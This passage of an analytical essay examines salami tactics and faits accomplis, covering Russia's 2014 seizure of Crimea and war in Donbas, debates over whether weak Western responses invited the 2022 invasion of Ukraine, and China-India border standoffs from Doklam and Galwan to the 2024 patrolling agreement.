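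Russia also cited Kosovo, which broke away from Serbia with Western support, as a precedent. Critics of NATO's intervention there have a fair complaint about double standards, but Russia was one of those critics. The Fact-Finding Mission had already observed in 2009 that Russia could hardly rely on a precedent it had always rejected.

Putin's strategic argument was that Ukraine might join NATO, whose ships would then replace Russia's at Sevastopol. Turchynov asked the council on 28 February about some form of association with NATO, but Russian troops had already taken the Crimean parliament, and Tymoshenko objected that applying would provoke Russia further. Putin's fear may have been sincere, but it is stronger as an explanation of why he wanted Crimea than as evidence that he had a right to it.

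### A deniable war in Donbas

Russia tried a method that took fewer resources in Donbas, the industrial east of Ukraine around Donetsk and Luhansk. In early March 2014, protesters there seized government buildings, and obscure local figures declared themselves "people's governors". One early separatist leader had sold shares in a pyramid scheme. Kofman and colleagues think Moscow encouraged the movement to force Kyiv into a federal system, which would have given Russia influence through the regions. They also think much of the local anger was genuine, since most people in the east had voted for Yanukovych.

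Ukrainian police cleared the buildings by 10 March and arrested several leaders. More dangerous men replaced them, notably Igor Girkin, known as Strelkov, a Russian veteran of several wars who allegedly worked for military intelligence. In April his fighters and others captured police stations and town halls, and he proclaimed a Donetsk People's Republic. He wanted secession, whereas Moscow seemed to prefer a federal Ukraine, and it is unclear whether he was following orders. Putin said there were no Russian units in eastern Ukraine and that local residents were doing everything, even as captured soldiers admitted to being Russian paratroopers.

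Unlike in Crimea, Ukraine fought back in the Donbas. Russia's denials of involvement may have made this easier, because Kyiv could call its campaign an "anti-terrorist operation" against rebels without declaring war on a nuclear power. By August 2014 the separatists were close to encirclement. Russia had been sending them tanks and air defences, and on 24 August it sent in perhaps 4,000 regular troops, who defeated the Ukrainians at Ilovaisk. A ceasefire signed in Minsk in September did not last. After another Ukrainian defeat, at Debaltseve, a second agreement in February 2015 obliged Kyiv to give the separatist regions special status.

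Deniability was much less useful in Donbas than in Crimea, where it hid professional soldiers for the few days they needed. To preserve it in Donbas, Moscow had to rely on men it could not fully control, and this went on long enough for Ukraine to organise an army.

### What the punishments cost Russia

The United States did very little to punish Russia in 2008. It flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates said he saw no reason to abandon a 45-year effort to avoid a military confrontation with Moscow.

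In 2014 President Barack Obama also ruled out war, but the G8 group of large economies suspended Russia indefinitely, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions in stages. Russia responded with an embargo on European farm products. Maass cites an estimate by Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's prime minister, of over $100 billion in damage from sanctions by the end of 2015. That is roughly 5 per cent of one year's national output, spread over nearly two years.

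The estimate is uncertain. The price of oil, Russia's main export, fell sharply from about $100 a barrel after August 2014, and the resulting loss is hard to separate from the effect of sanctions. The prime minister also had reason to blame foreigners for the recession. Not all of the loss resulted from the seizure of Crimea, because governments added sanctions as the war in Donbas grew.

Maass explains the annexation of Crimea with his model's second scenario, in which an attacker moves despite expecting punishment. Putin secured the naval base and obstructed Ukraine's path to NATO, and his approval rating rose by about 20 points to over 80 per cent. Maass adds that Putin probably expected less damage, because he could not foresee the fall in oil prices.

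The explanation is plausible but hard to disprove, because whenever a state accepts punishment for a seizure, one can infer that it valued the prize more than avoiding the punishment. Independent evidence of what Putin expected would test it better, but Maass acknowledges that little is known outside Putin's inner circle about his planning.

### Was Crimea a slice?

Russia's seizure of Crimea was a fait accompli, but it was not small. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues in *Why Putin took Crimea* that Putin overturned the assumptions of Europe's post-Cold War order "in a single stroke". Salami tactics work in nearly the opposite way, through a series of small steps. Maass calls the seizure limited because it stopped short of what would provoke American military retaliation. By that standard, almost any seizure from a country without a nuclear-armed protector would count as limited.

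Russia's seizure of Crimea also seems to have been partly improvised. Russia may have had a contingency plan since 2004, and the military operation went smoothly. But the Crimean parliament moved the referendum from 25 May to 30 March and then to 16 March. Kofman and colleagues suggest that Moscow may have considered leaving Crimea's status unresolved, and decided on annexation only after it met no resistance. Maass accepts that Putin would probably have preferred Yanukovych to stay in power. His definition of salami tactics allows for opportunism, so improvisation alone does not exclude the case.

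His stronger claim is that Georgia and Ukraine belong to one series, in which Russia expanded at the expense of the United States. Thomas de Waal (2015), in *The Still-Topical Tagliavini Report*, warned against rewriting the history of 2008 in light of Ukraine, because the two conflicts were so different. Georgia started the large-scale fighting in 2008, while Ukraine did not fire first in Crimea. The conflicts were also six years apart and had different countries as victims.

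The minutes of 28 February nevertheless show a connection between the two seizures that does not depend on a Russian plan. Ukraine's leaders held back partly because they had seen what happened to Georgia when it used force. The earlier war had led them to expect more harm from resisting, even though it had also given them more reason to fear Russia's aims. Treisman (2018) argues in *Putin's Pivot* that Crimea in turn began a lasting habit of taking risks without an exit strategy.

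The term "salami tactics" describes Russia's three-week takeover of Crimea in 2014 better than it describes the six years from the war in Georgia to that takeover. Kyiv lost control of Crimea's parliament building on 27 February, an airport on 28 February, and the use of its bases by 2 March. At each point, Russia could still have stopped and denied involvement, and a Ukrainian response looked more dangerous than one more loss.

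## Whether weak Western responses invited the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south on 24 February 2022, many politicians and analysts blamed Western governments' earlier caution. *Putin's unpunished Crimean crime set the stage for Russia's 2022 invasion* (Atlantic Council, 2024) makes the typical argument that the inadequate response to the seizure of Crimea emboldened Vladimir Putin.

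The claim that weak Western responses invited the invasion means that Russia would not have invaded if Western governments had responded more strongly between 2014 and 2021. This is true only if governments could realistically have made a stronger response that would have changed Putin's decision. Evidence that the response was weak and that an invasion followed is not enough to show this.

A weak Western response to the seizure of Crimea could have influenced Putin in two ways. He might have concluded that Western governments generally lack resolve, in which case the chaotic American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021 would also matter. Or he might have drawn the narrower lesson that taking Ukrainian land brings tolerable sanctions but no foreign military intervention. Western governments could correct the narrower lesson by acting more firmly over Ukraine, but to avoid a general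 reputation for weakness they would have to stand firm even in places they care little about.

### Sanctions, arms and a pipeline

The 2014 sanctions did some damage, but the European Union remained Russia's main trading partner until 2022. Foreign Policy's *The Long, Destructive Shadow of Obama's Russia Doctrine* also criticises President Barack Obama for refusing to arm Ukraine and for leaving diplomacy to France and Germany, which depended heavily on Russian trade.

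Obama did send equipment such as body armour, night-vision devices, patrol boats and radars for locating mortars. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), the Trump administration announced in 2017 that it was willing to provide lethal weapons. ABC News reported that the first sale of Javelin anti-tank weapons included 210 missiles and 37 launchers, worth $47 million. Ukraine had American-made lethal weapons before then, contrary to the usual story. DFRLab's *Lethal Weapons to Ukraine* (2018) traces them to 2015, before Washington began supplying such weapons directly.

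Germany meanwhile increased its dependence on Russian energy. In 2015, after the Crimea sanctions took effect, German and other European companies signed the contracts for Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline under the Baltic Sea, according to the Duitsland Instituut's *President Steinmeier geeft fouten toe in Ruslandbeleid* (2022). Critics said the pipeline would weaken Ukraine by taking away its business transporting Russian gas to Europe. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, Germany's foreign minister in 2014 and later its president, was still defending it in 2021 as one of the last bridges between Russia and Europe. Construction finished that September, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz halted the project days before the invasion. Neftegaz.RU's *German president Steinmeier* reported in April 2022 that Steinmeier now called his support for the pipeline a mistake.

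The Nord Stream 2 pipeline clearly failed to restrain Putin, who invaded before it had delivered any gas. It is less clear that the pipeline encouraged him. He may have expected Germany to oppose harsh sanctions to protect its gas supply, but he was also willing to risk losing the pipeline.

Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general from 2014 to 2024, said after leaving office that arming Ukraine more after 2014 "might have prevented" the invasion, or at least made Russia less ready to launch one. He told Politico that NATO's policy against lethal aid had made sending more weapons very difficult (The Kyiv Independent's *More weapons for Ukraine in 2014 could have prevented full-scale war*, 2024). According to the journalist Bob Woodward, Joe Biden, who was Obama's vice-president in 2014, told a friend in December 2023 that the United States "did nothing" and that Obama had never taken Putin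 seriously (ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*).

These men knew which options Western governments had rejected, but they had no special knowledge of how Putin would have reacted to those options. Biden's remark is second-hand and, taken literally, untrue. Stoltenberg was arguing in the same interview for looser restrictions on Ukraine's use of Western weapons, and saying that past caution had done harm helped his case.

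Bettina Renz, a security scholar at the University of Nottingham, argues in a US Army War College podcast that the West never had a strategy to deter an invasion of Ukraine. NATO strengthened the defences of its own eastern members but repeatedly ruled out fighting for Ukraine, and its aid there focused on long-term reform. Western governments did not threaten to arm Ukraine in response to an invasion until early 2022, when one was almost inevitable. If Renz is right, we can't tell from the invasion whether a serious attempt at deterrence would have worked.

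Western governments also had reasons for their caution. In *Weaponizing Risk*, Echevarria (2025) rejects the charge that NATO was feckless and thinks analysts have underrated how well Russia deterred the alliance. A bolder policy after 2014 would have meant accepting some of the risks NATO was trying to avoid.

### Does backing down bring more challenges?

Schelling thought that a government's response to one challenge affects what its rivals expect in the next, even when the two are very different. Later researchers found little evidence of this effect in the historical record. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics* (1996), studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation for resolve is not worth fighting for. In his view, leaders tend to attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances, so they don't expect it to retreat again.

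Daryl Press's *What causes credibility?* (2001) uses American and British archives to study the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet officials in Washington and London found its threats more credible over time. They judged Moscow by its current power and interests, although they worried constantly about their own reputations. Press reached a similar conclusion about the 1930s, the favourite example of people who think weakness invites aggression. German leaders judged British and French threats by the military balance and paid little attention to whether the two countries had kept earlier promises.

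Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, replied that Press and Mercer were wrong to look for reputation's effects in leaders' discussions during crises. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used an opponent's past behaviour to estimate how much it cares, so their discussions concentrate on new information such as troop movements. Before Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not use force over a colonial question. A historian who read only the records of the later crisis would miss this reasoning.

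They therefore tested whether countries that back down face more challenges afterwards. Their dataset covers 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to wars. They gave a country a bad reputation score if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and the score faded to zero over ten years. They controlled for power, distance, alliances and the number of disputes the country had recently been in.

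- A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years.
- When they left out the challengers to whom the country had yielded, the increase was about 60 per cent.
- A country that had yielded over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over other matters had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and it was not statistically significant.

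Countries may yield and attract challenges for the same reason, such as a weakness that the controls miss. But the main result held when each pair of countries was compared only with itself over time. The effect was strongest when the same challenger raised the same issue. This suggests that challengers learn specific lessons from a country's yielding more than they respond to a general reputation.

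The study's implications for the West are less clear. Ukraine was the country that yielded territory in 2014, when it lost Crimea almost without fighting. The United States and Germany were outsiders to that dispute, and the study did not measure what happens when outsiders respond mildly. Even for Ukraine, the score from 2014 would have faded to three-tenths of its original value by 2022, and Ukraine had fought hard in Donbas in the meantime. The study therefore gives more support to the idea that Crimea's easy fall encouraged another attack than to the idea that mild sanctions did.

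Keren Yarhi-Milo, one of its two authors, writes in "The Credibility Trap" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024) that Putin's decision to invade in 2022 may have had everything to do with his own psychology, and that American political polarisation may have encouraged him more than anything Washington did abroad.

The timing also counts against the withdrawal from Afghanistan as the cause. On the day Russia invaded, Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, called the withdrawal an invitation to autocrats (Washington Examiner, *Afghanistan debacle played role in Putin's Ukraine decision, general says*). But Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine by April 2021, four months before Kabul fell. In *Weakness is Lethal*, a study for the Institute for the Study of War, Bugayova, Stepanenko and Kagan (2023) think Putin probably began preparing in late 2020 or early 2021, and they treat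 the withdrawal only as reinforcing his expectations.

### The failure of Minsk

Another explanation is that small steps had stopped working for Russia. It gained land through the seizures of 2014 but lost influence over the rest of Ukraine, partly because the seizures took many of the most pro-Russian voters out of Ukrainian elections. Moscow hoped to recover that influence through the second Minsk agreement, which representatives of Russia, Ukraine, the separatists and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe signed on 12 February 2015.

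The agreement required Ukraine to grant the separatists an amnesty, discuss local elections and special status with them, and change its constitution to decentralise power. Bugayova and her co-authors stress that the text treated Russia as a mediator and placed no obligations on it, even though Russian troops had fought in the war. If Kyiv had carried out the terms as Moscow understood them, Russia's allies in Donbas would have had a near-veto over Ukraine's turn to the West.

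Neither side carried out the Minsk agreements. Volodymyr Zelensky, who won Ukraine's presidency in April 2019 on a promise of peace, at first tried to make progress despite opposition from radical nationalists. Steinmeier had proposed a formula to break the deadlock, but it did not work, according to BM.GE, a Georgian business news site. Zelensky's team later said the agreement needed rethinking and blamed Russia for the stalemate.

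Simon Saradzhyan, in Russia Matters' *What Led to Putin's Blunder in Ukraine?* (2023), thinks Putin may by then have believed he had no peaceful options left. Bugayova and her colleagues agree, even though they disagree with Saradzhyan about NATO. They also point to earlier failures, such as Putin's attempts to install a friendly government in Kyiv and to draw Ukraine into his economic union.

### NATO and the charge of provocation

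The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that the "taproot of the trouble" was a Western strategy of drawing Ukraine away from Russia. Quillette's *A Failure of Deterrence* (2022) quotes him but disagrees. On Mearsheimer's view, the West did too much in Ukraine, and sending more weapons would have brought the war sooner. In late 2021 Russia demanded that NATO stop expanding eastwards, remove the military infrastructure it had placed in Eastern Europe since 1997, and keep missiles that could hit Russia out of Europe. Putin had said that a missile fired from Kharkiv could reach Moscow in seven to ten minutes.

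Bugayova and her colleagues reply that Ukraine was nowhere near joining NATO. The alliance had promised it eventual membership in 2008 but never gave it the formal plan that usually precedes entry. Ukraine was officially non-aligned when Russia seized Crimea, and gave up that status only afterwards. Russia also moved units meant to defend it against NATO to the Ukrainian front, which would be reckless if it expected NATO to attack.

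This is good evidence that Putin did not fear that an attack or Ukraine's NATO membership was imminent, but weaker evidence that he was unconcerned about NATO's growing role in Ukraine. NATO members were training at least 10,000 Ukrainian troops a year, and American military aid was about $370 million in the 2020 financial year. Between 2013 and 2020, Ukraine's military budget rose from 3 to 11 per cent of Russia's. Saradzhyan thinks this made the Kremlin wonder how much longer its army could keep Ukraine from integrating with the West. The aid, which Stoltenberg considers too small to deter Putin, may have persuaded him not to wait.

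The two criticisms of Western policy are compatible. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Russo-Ukrainian War* (2022) attributes the invasion both to Russia's desperation to keep Ukraine out of NATO and to gaps in deterrence that Russia's seizure of Crimea had exposed. An essay in The Wilson Quarterly (2024) faults the United States for promising Ukraine too much and then treating the conflict as secondary.

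### A war that was supposed to be easy

Saradzhyan suggests that misjudgement may have been decisive. He had predicted in 2021 that Putin would not attempt a full-scale invasion, because the public evidence clearly showed it would be a bad idea. By a common rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's ground forces, and Russia had only about twice Ukraine's. Russia also faced the prospect of an insurgency, much harsher sanctions and the cost of occupation.

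Officials in the FSB, Russia's security service, reportedly told Putin that Ukrainian civilians would welcome Russian soldiers. Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian oligarch whose daughter is Putin's goddaughter, reportedly said they would bring flowers. Russia's foreign intelligence service and general staff had doubts, according to the *Financial Times*, but Putin had ignored similar warnings before he seized Crimea, and had succeeded. Russian soldiers packed dress uniforms for the invasion. In early March, Putin reportedly told Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, that the Ukrainians were tougher "than I was told".

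Western experts made some of the same mistakes. Two days before the invasion, America's top general, Mark Milley, told Ukraine's foreign minister that the Russians would be in Kyiv within days. Putin's confidence predated most of the Western policies that critics blame. Bugayova and colleagues report that in September 2014 he assured a European official that two weeks would be enough to capture Kyiv.

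These explanations can combine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that control of Ukraine is worth 50 to Putin and he sees a 0.1 chance of failure. He expects to lose 10 from the operation itself and another 20 from the punishment. Invading is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 10 − 20 = 15, so he invades. If he had expected a punishment of 40, or a 0.5 chance of failure with the punishment still at 20, the result would have been −5 and he would have held back. This follows Maass's model in assuming that an attacker who does nothing loses nothing, but Putin may have thought he was losing Ukraine anyway.

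But if he thought waiting was worth −10, he would have invaded in either case, because −5 is better. Only the heavier punishment and the more realistic view of Ukraine together, which give −25, would have stopped him. HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, similarly argues that even a small expected gain can make war attractive when peace looks bad enough.

### What evidence would settle it

The explanations overlap, but they imply different things about what Putin and his advisers were discussing in 2020 and 2021.

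| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| General reputation for weakness | Early discussions that draw on Afghanistan or Syria | A firm decision before the withdrawal from Afghanistan |
| Low expected cost in Ukraine | Forecasts of sanctions and arms deliveries based on 2014 | Accurate forecasts of the 2022 response |
| Provocation by NATO | Readiness to cancel the invasion in return for Ukrainian neutrality | Refusal of a credible offer of neutrality |
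| Failure of small steps | War planning that grew as hopes for Minsk faded | Firm war plans while Moscow still expected Minsk to work |
| Misjudged resistance | Forecasts of a quick collapse that Putin believed | Forecasts of a long war that he accepted |

Most of what is publicly known about those discussions comes from unnamed insiders and people who met Putin, so the tests remain incomplete. The evidence is strongest that Russia misjudged Ukrainian resistance, and there is some evidence that it expected the consequences to be mild. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that no one could have predicted sanctions on the central bank. The bank was apparently surprised too, since it had left nearly half of its $630 billion in reserves where Western governments could freeze them.

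The Kremlin's surprise at the sanctions does not prove that the mild response of 2014 had misled it. Outside the Kremlin, it was common to expect harsh sanctions. An analyst recalls in The Moscow Times' *The World Missed the Warning of 2014 Ukraine Invasion* (2024) that he had thought the prospect of much harsher sanctions was deterring Russia from breaking the truce. Western governments might have changed the Kremlin's forecast by threatening the central bank's reserves in advance. More weapons for Ukraine might also have helped, but Putin had already overlooked the improvement in Ukraine's army and could have overlooked a larger one.

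There is little evidence that a general reputation for weakness invited the invasion. Bugayova and her colleagues cite an unnamed former intelligence official who claimed that Yuri Kovalchuk, a banker and close friend of Putin, told him during the pandemic that the West was weak and the time was ripe. This is relevant if true, but it is unclear whether Kovalchuk was thinking of Crimea, Afghanistan or Western decline in general. As for provocation, nobody tested whether Ukrainian neutrality alone would have satisfied Putin, because his demands of late 2021 went far beyond Ukraine.

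On this evidence, it is defensible to say, as Stoltenberg does, that a stronger response "might have prevented" the invasion, but not that it would have. A stronger response could have led Putin to expect worse consequences, but to be deterred he also had to believe that Ukraine would fight.

### The end of slicing

Putin abandoned salami tactics when he launched the invasion. An open drive on Kyiv was too large to pass as minor, and the West responded with weapons for Ukraine and financial penalties on Russia that it had held back after his smaller steps.

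Weak Western responses may explain why Putin thought he could bear the consequences of a large war, but the failure of the Minsk agreements better explains why he gave up on small seizures. If those seizures had been getting him what he wanted with little penalty, he had good reason to continue them. Three days before the invasion he recognised the two separatist republics in Donbas as independent, and he could have sent troops openly into the land the separatists already held and stopped there.

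The 2022 invasion put Russia's earlier gains at risk. Russia had taken Crimea with about six deaths. By February 2023, according to an estimate cited by Saradzhyan, 130,000 Russian servicemen had been killed or severely wounded, and Russia had lost 57 per cent of the territory it had captured since the invasion. Later that year, Bugayova and colleagues wrote that Ukraine was making Crimea increasingly untenable for Russian forces.

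In late August 2026, more than twelve years after annexing Crimea, Russia was still fighting to keep what it had taken. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, visited Moscow at that time to urge a deal and argued that Russia's military and economic position was deteriorating. Putin had set aside time to see him but decided against it after hearing the message, according to a source quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026).

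## The China–India border from Doklam to Galwan and after

China and India both have nuclear weapons, and they have not gone to war over their Himalayan border since 1962. They have instead made many small moves along the *Line of Actual Control* (LAC), which separates the land each holds. The line is unmarked on the ground, and in many places the governments disagree about where it runs.

### A line that both armies patrol

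Where the two countries' versions of the line differ, each army patrols to the limit of its own claim and then returns to camp, so both regularly cross ground that the other side claims. Either side can take such ground by staying there or by blocking the only track that leads to it. The other side may lose only a patrol route that its soldiers used once or twice a year, which is too small a loss to be a good reason for war.

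The Indian analyst Manoj Joshi thinks China exploits this ambiguity deliberately. He describes episodes at Depsang in 2013, Chumar in 2014 and the lake Pangong Tso in 2019 in which Chinese troops occupied ground where the claims overlap and stopped Indian patrols.

Between 1993 and 2013 the two governments signed several agreements to keep these encounters harmless. The first, the 1993 *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace and Tranquility* (Peace Agreements Database), banned the use or threat of force and required soldiers who crossed the LAC to pull back as soon as the other side cautioned them. It had some early success. In 1995, according to Singh's *Three Agreements and Five Principles Between India and China*, the two sides agreed to dismantle the four border posts that stood closest together. But the 1993 agreement required both armies to respect a line whose position they disputed,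 and it left them to check the disputed stretches jointly "when necessary", a task they have never finished.

Later agreements regulated what happened when patrols met. Under a 2005 protocol, both patrols had to stop where they were and unfurl banners asking the other to leave. The Indian journalist Ajay Banerjee says there are 400 to 500 of these banner drills a year. The *Inter-State Border Defence Cooperation Agreement between India and China* (Peace Agreements Database), signed in 2013, also banned following the other side's patrols where the two countries disagreed about the line. It did not settle the question of roads. The Hindu reported that India's ambassador in Beijing, S. Jaishankar, said the agreement did not affect India's right to build at the border.

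### Doklam, 2017

A road caused the standoff at Doklam, a plateau near where China, India and Bhutan meet. China and Bhutan claim the plateau. India does not claim it, but the area leads towards the Siliguri corridor, the narrow strip of land that joins India's north-eastern states to the rest of the country.

In June 2017 Indian soldiers, acting on Bhutan's behalf, blocked the Chinese army from building a road towards the Jhamperi ridge. China could then continue only by pushing aside the troops of another nuclear power, much like the driver in Schelling's example who finds a car parked across the road. The two armies faced each other for 73 days. On 28 August, according to The Diplomat (2022), they agreed on an "expeditious disengagement of border personnel at the face-off site".

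That wording covered only one site. NDTV reported a month later that China had moved its troops and bulldozers 10 kilometres away, where they were widening existing tracks. The Diplomat (2017) examined satellite images that suggest China had begun this work during the standoff, although the tracks connected to a road it had used since at least 2005. DFRLab's *Development on the Doklam Plateau* (2018) found a dense network of Chinese trenches. According to India TV, India maintained that nothing new had happened at the face-off site or in its vicinity. The claim may have been true of the site, but it is hard to reconcile with the trenches unless "vicinity" means a very small area.

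From 2019 China also built roads and permanent structures along the Amo Chu, a river valley in Bhutan. Takshashila Institution's *China, India and Doklam in 2020* (2021), an Indian study of satellite images, concluded that the new sites might let China outflank the Indian positions. CNN (2020) reported on images showing a new village, Pangda, on the Bhutanese side of the disputed border, and military storage bunkers near Doklam. NDTV images described by The Wire showed a second village almost complete by 2022 and a third under construction by China. A new road there could give China access to a strategic ridge on the plateau.

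Blocking therefore worked where Indian soldiers stood and gained India several years, but it did not end China's effort to reach the ridge. The Takshashila study blames India's conciliatory attitude after 2017, but a tougher India would still have had to block each new road separately, in a valley that is not India's and, in Bhutan's view, is not China's either. The villages also make China's advance harder to reverse, because removing families is a much more serious step than blocking road construction.

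### Ladakh and the fight at Galwan

In April 2020 China diverted troops from an exercise in Tibet to its border with Ladakh, a high, dry region in India's far north. *Negotiating the India-China Standoff* (Chadha 2024), a Carnegie India study, gives the fullest account of what followed. It compares the two governments' statements and is also based on interviews with Indian officials, but not Chinese ones.

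Chinese troops moved forward in the Galwan Valley, around Gogra and Hot Springs, and on the north shore of Pangong Tso. At Depsang they blocked a bottleneck that Indians call the Y-Junction, cutting off five patrol points that Indian soldiers had last reached in January or February. At Demchok they pitched tents at a stream junction on another patrol route. Joshi notes that China also appeared in some places not previously in dispute.

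Senior commanders met on 6 June and agreed on a process for separating their troops. On the night of 15 June, soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley. India acknowledged 20 deaths, and China later acknowledged four. These were the first deaths in a clash on this border since 1975.

India said that Chinese soldiers had tried to build structures just across the LAC and turned violent when Indian troops stopped them. China said that Indian soldiers had crossed the line and attacked Chinese personnel who had come to negotiate. Each government placed the fight on its own side of the LAC. India also said that China's claim in the valley contradicted China's past position.

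Neither side used firearms, and Firstpost's *Galwan Valley face-off* (2020) reported that India's foreign ministry cited the agreements of 1996 and 2005 to explain its soldiers' restraint. The agreements may well have prevented a gun battle, but they did not keep the soldiers apart. Soldiers who expect no shooting may be more willing to push and punch.

Small steps are dangerous partly because there are so many of them. If just one banner drill in 10,000 ended in a fatal brawl, 400 drills a year would lead to one about every 25 years, even if neither government wanted it. Local commanders could easily ignore the danger because it would be tiny on any given day. At Galwan the risk was probably much higher than usual, because the troops were already angry and were facing each other for weeks instead of meeting briefly on patrol.

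The deaths also made it harder for China to treat its moves as minor. India refused to restore normal relations until the border was calm. It banned dozens of Chinese apps, including TikTok, two weeks after the fight, and banned more in September. India had already begun requiring government approval for Chinese investment in April, before the fight, to prevent cheap takeovers during the pandemic.

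These measures did not quickly reverse China's moves. Beijing clearly wanted them lifted, since its diplomats repeatedly asked India to put the border in its "appropriate" place and resume other business. But the measures hurt India too. By July 2024 the Indian government's *Economic Survey* had suggested more investment from China, which Chadha lists among the developments that preceded a renewed effort to settle the standoff.

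### China's case against India

Chinese officials and scholars argue that India changed the situation first. In October 2020 a foreign ministry spokesman called Indian building and troop deployments along the border "the root cause of tensions". Lan Jianxue, a researcher at an institute affiliated with the ministry, accused India of "salami slicing" Chinese territory. Hu Shisheng and Wang Jun wrote in 2022 that Indian roads ran close to, on or across the lines China claimed to control, and that almost every major face-off this century had involved such construction.

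In August 2019 India ended the autonomy of the state of Jammu and Kashmir and made Ladakh a separate territory governed from New Delhi. China also objected to this legal change, saying that it harmed Chinese sovereignty. India considers Aksai Chin, a plateau that China holds, part of Ladakh, and its home minister repeated that claim in parliament.

The complaint about roads is the stronger of the two. A road lets an army patrol more often and reinforce faster, so it can shift the balance at the border even if it lies entirely on land the builder already holds. It could count as a slice under Maass's definition. Whether Indian roads also crossed the LAC depends on whose version of the line one uses. The change in Ladakh's status did not move any soldiers and left Aksai Chin under Chinese control, though Beijing could reasonably have seen it as a sign of India's future aims.

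Chadha thinks China saw Indian construction as part of an American plan to contain it, and used pressure at the border to discourage India from taking part. This would explain why China acted in several places at once. But Indian officials told him they could not make sense of China's decision, and he had to infer its motives from public statements and Chinese scholars' writings. Even if India's roads alarmed Beijing, blocking Indian patrols at Depsang went further than building roads in response.

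### India takes the heights

By August, talks had stalled. Chinese troops had left one part of the Galwan Valley in July but remained on the north shore of Pangong Tso. On the night of 29 August, Indian troops occupied heights in the Kailash range, south of the lake. The Indian army called this Operation Snow Leopard. According to South Asian Voices, an ethnically Tibetan mountain unit climbed seven summits overlooking Chinese positions on both shores and the Chinese camp at Moldo. India then put tanks on two of the passes for the first time.

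India said it was pre-empting a Chinese attempt to change the status quo. It treats the ridgeline as the LAC, so by its own account its troops had not crossed. China accused them of crossing illegally. India had carried out a fait accompli of its own, and China now had to accept it, fight uphill or offer something in return.

China first tried to get the heights back without giving anything up. StratNews Global's *India's Chushul Move Checkmates China* reported that the Chinese delegation at the September talks kept demanding that India leave the heights before any other withdrawal. India refused, and in February 2021 both armies agreed to withdraw from the north and south shores of the lake. India gave up the heights, and China left its forward positions.

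Indian officials told Chadha that the operation brought China back to negotiations, and he largely agrees. China asked for the defence ministers' meeting of 4 September, a week after India took the heights. The foreign ministers agreed on a joint statement on 10 September, the first from any of the talks. China later built a bridge across the lake, which an Indian official described as a way around the threat from those heights.

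The officials who planned the operation have an interest in praising it. AsiaGlobal Online also credits a wider mobilisation that included fighter aircraft and naval deployments, and five months passed before either side withdrew from the lake. Still, the final exchange is difficult to explain without the heights. By agreeing to leave them, India gave China something it wanted, which a protest or a threat of sanctions could not have done. In Maass's terms, the operation raised v, the chance of reversing China's gains, without an assault on the Chinese bunkers.

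The Pioneer's *Kailash card used, Depsang in limbo* criticised India for giving up its best bargaining chip for one stretch of lakeshore. The criticism has some merit, since Depsang and Demchok remained blocked for more than three and a half years afterwards. But China might have refused a larger trade, and India would have had to keep troops and tanks on the mountains while it waited. China also later left Gogra and Hot Springs without India making a comparable seizure.

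A counter-seizure of this kind requires valuable, unoccupied ground nearby and troops who can reach it before the rival does. It also risks widening the dispute. South Asian Voices describes the hours of the August operation as the most dangerous of the standoff, despite the deaths at Galwan. If China had responded by taking another hill, the two armies could have ended up with more places to fight over and no settlement.

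### Withdrawals and buffer zones

The armies then withdrew from one place at a time over more than four years. Where they separated between 2020 and 2022, they created *buffer zones*, strips of land that neither side patrols.

| Place | Withdrawal | Indian patrols by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Galwan Valley | July 2020 | None in the buffer zone |
| Pangong Tso | February 2021 | None in the buffer zone |
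| Gogra | August 2021 | None in the buffer zone |
| Hot Springs | September 2022 | None in the buffer zone |
| Depsang | October 2024 | Resumed |
| Demchok | October 2024 | Resumed |

The buffer on the north shore of Pangong Tso shows why these arrangements were controversial. Mountain spurs called "Fingers" run down to the lake, and Indian soldiers used to patrol as far as Finger 8. The new buffer runs eight kilometres from Finger 3 to Finger 8, on what India regards as its side of the LAC, according to Deccan Herald (2024). China had to vacate the bunkers and observation posts it had built there, but Indian soldiers could no longer patrol the area.

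India's defence minister said in 2021 that the withdrawal would "substantially restore" the earlier situation at the lake. An essay from the Centre for Policy Research (2022) argued that China had instead presented India with a fait accompli and permanently altered the status quo. The essay's description is more accurate for patrols. If China mainly wanted to keep Indian soldiers away, a buffer achieved much of that without China having to occupy the ground. But China had to give up most of what it had taken at the lake, so it fell short if it wanted the ground itself.

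### The arrangement of October 2024

China had long refused to discuss Depsang and Demchok as part of the 2020 crisis, calling them older disputes. On 21 October 2024, India announced an agreement on patrolling in both places. Two days later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Xi Jinping held their first formal meeting since the standoff began. The Wire (2024) reported that by 2 November India had started what it called "verification patrolling" on "mutually agreed terms".

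Army sources said troops in the two areas would return to their April 2020 positions and patrols, Deccan Herald reported. Bhat (2026) is generally sceptical of Chinese promises in the opinion article *Sino-Indian transactions of territory and trade*, but counts renewed access to Depsang's patrol points 10 to 13 as a real gain for India.

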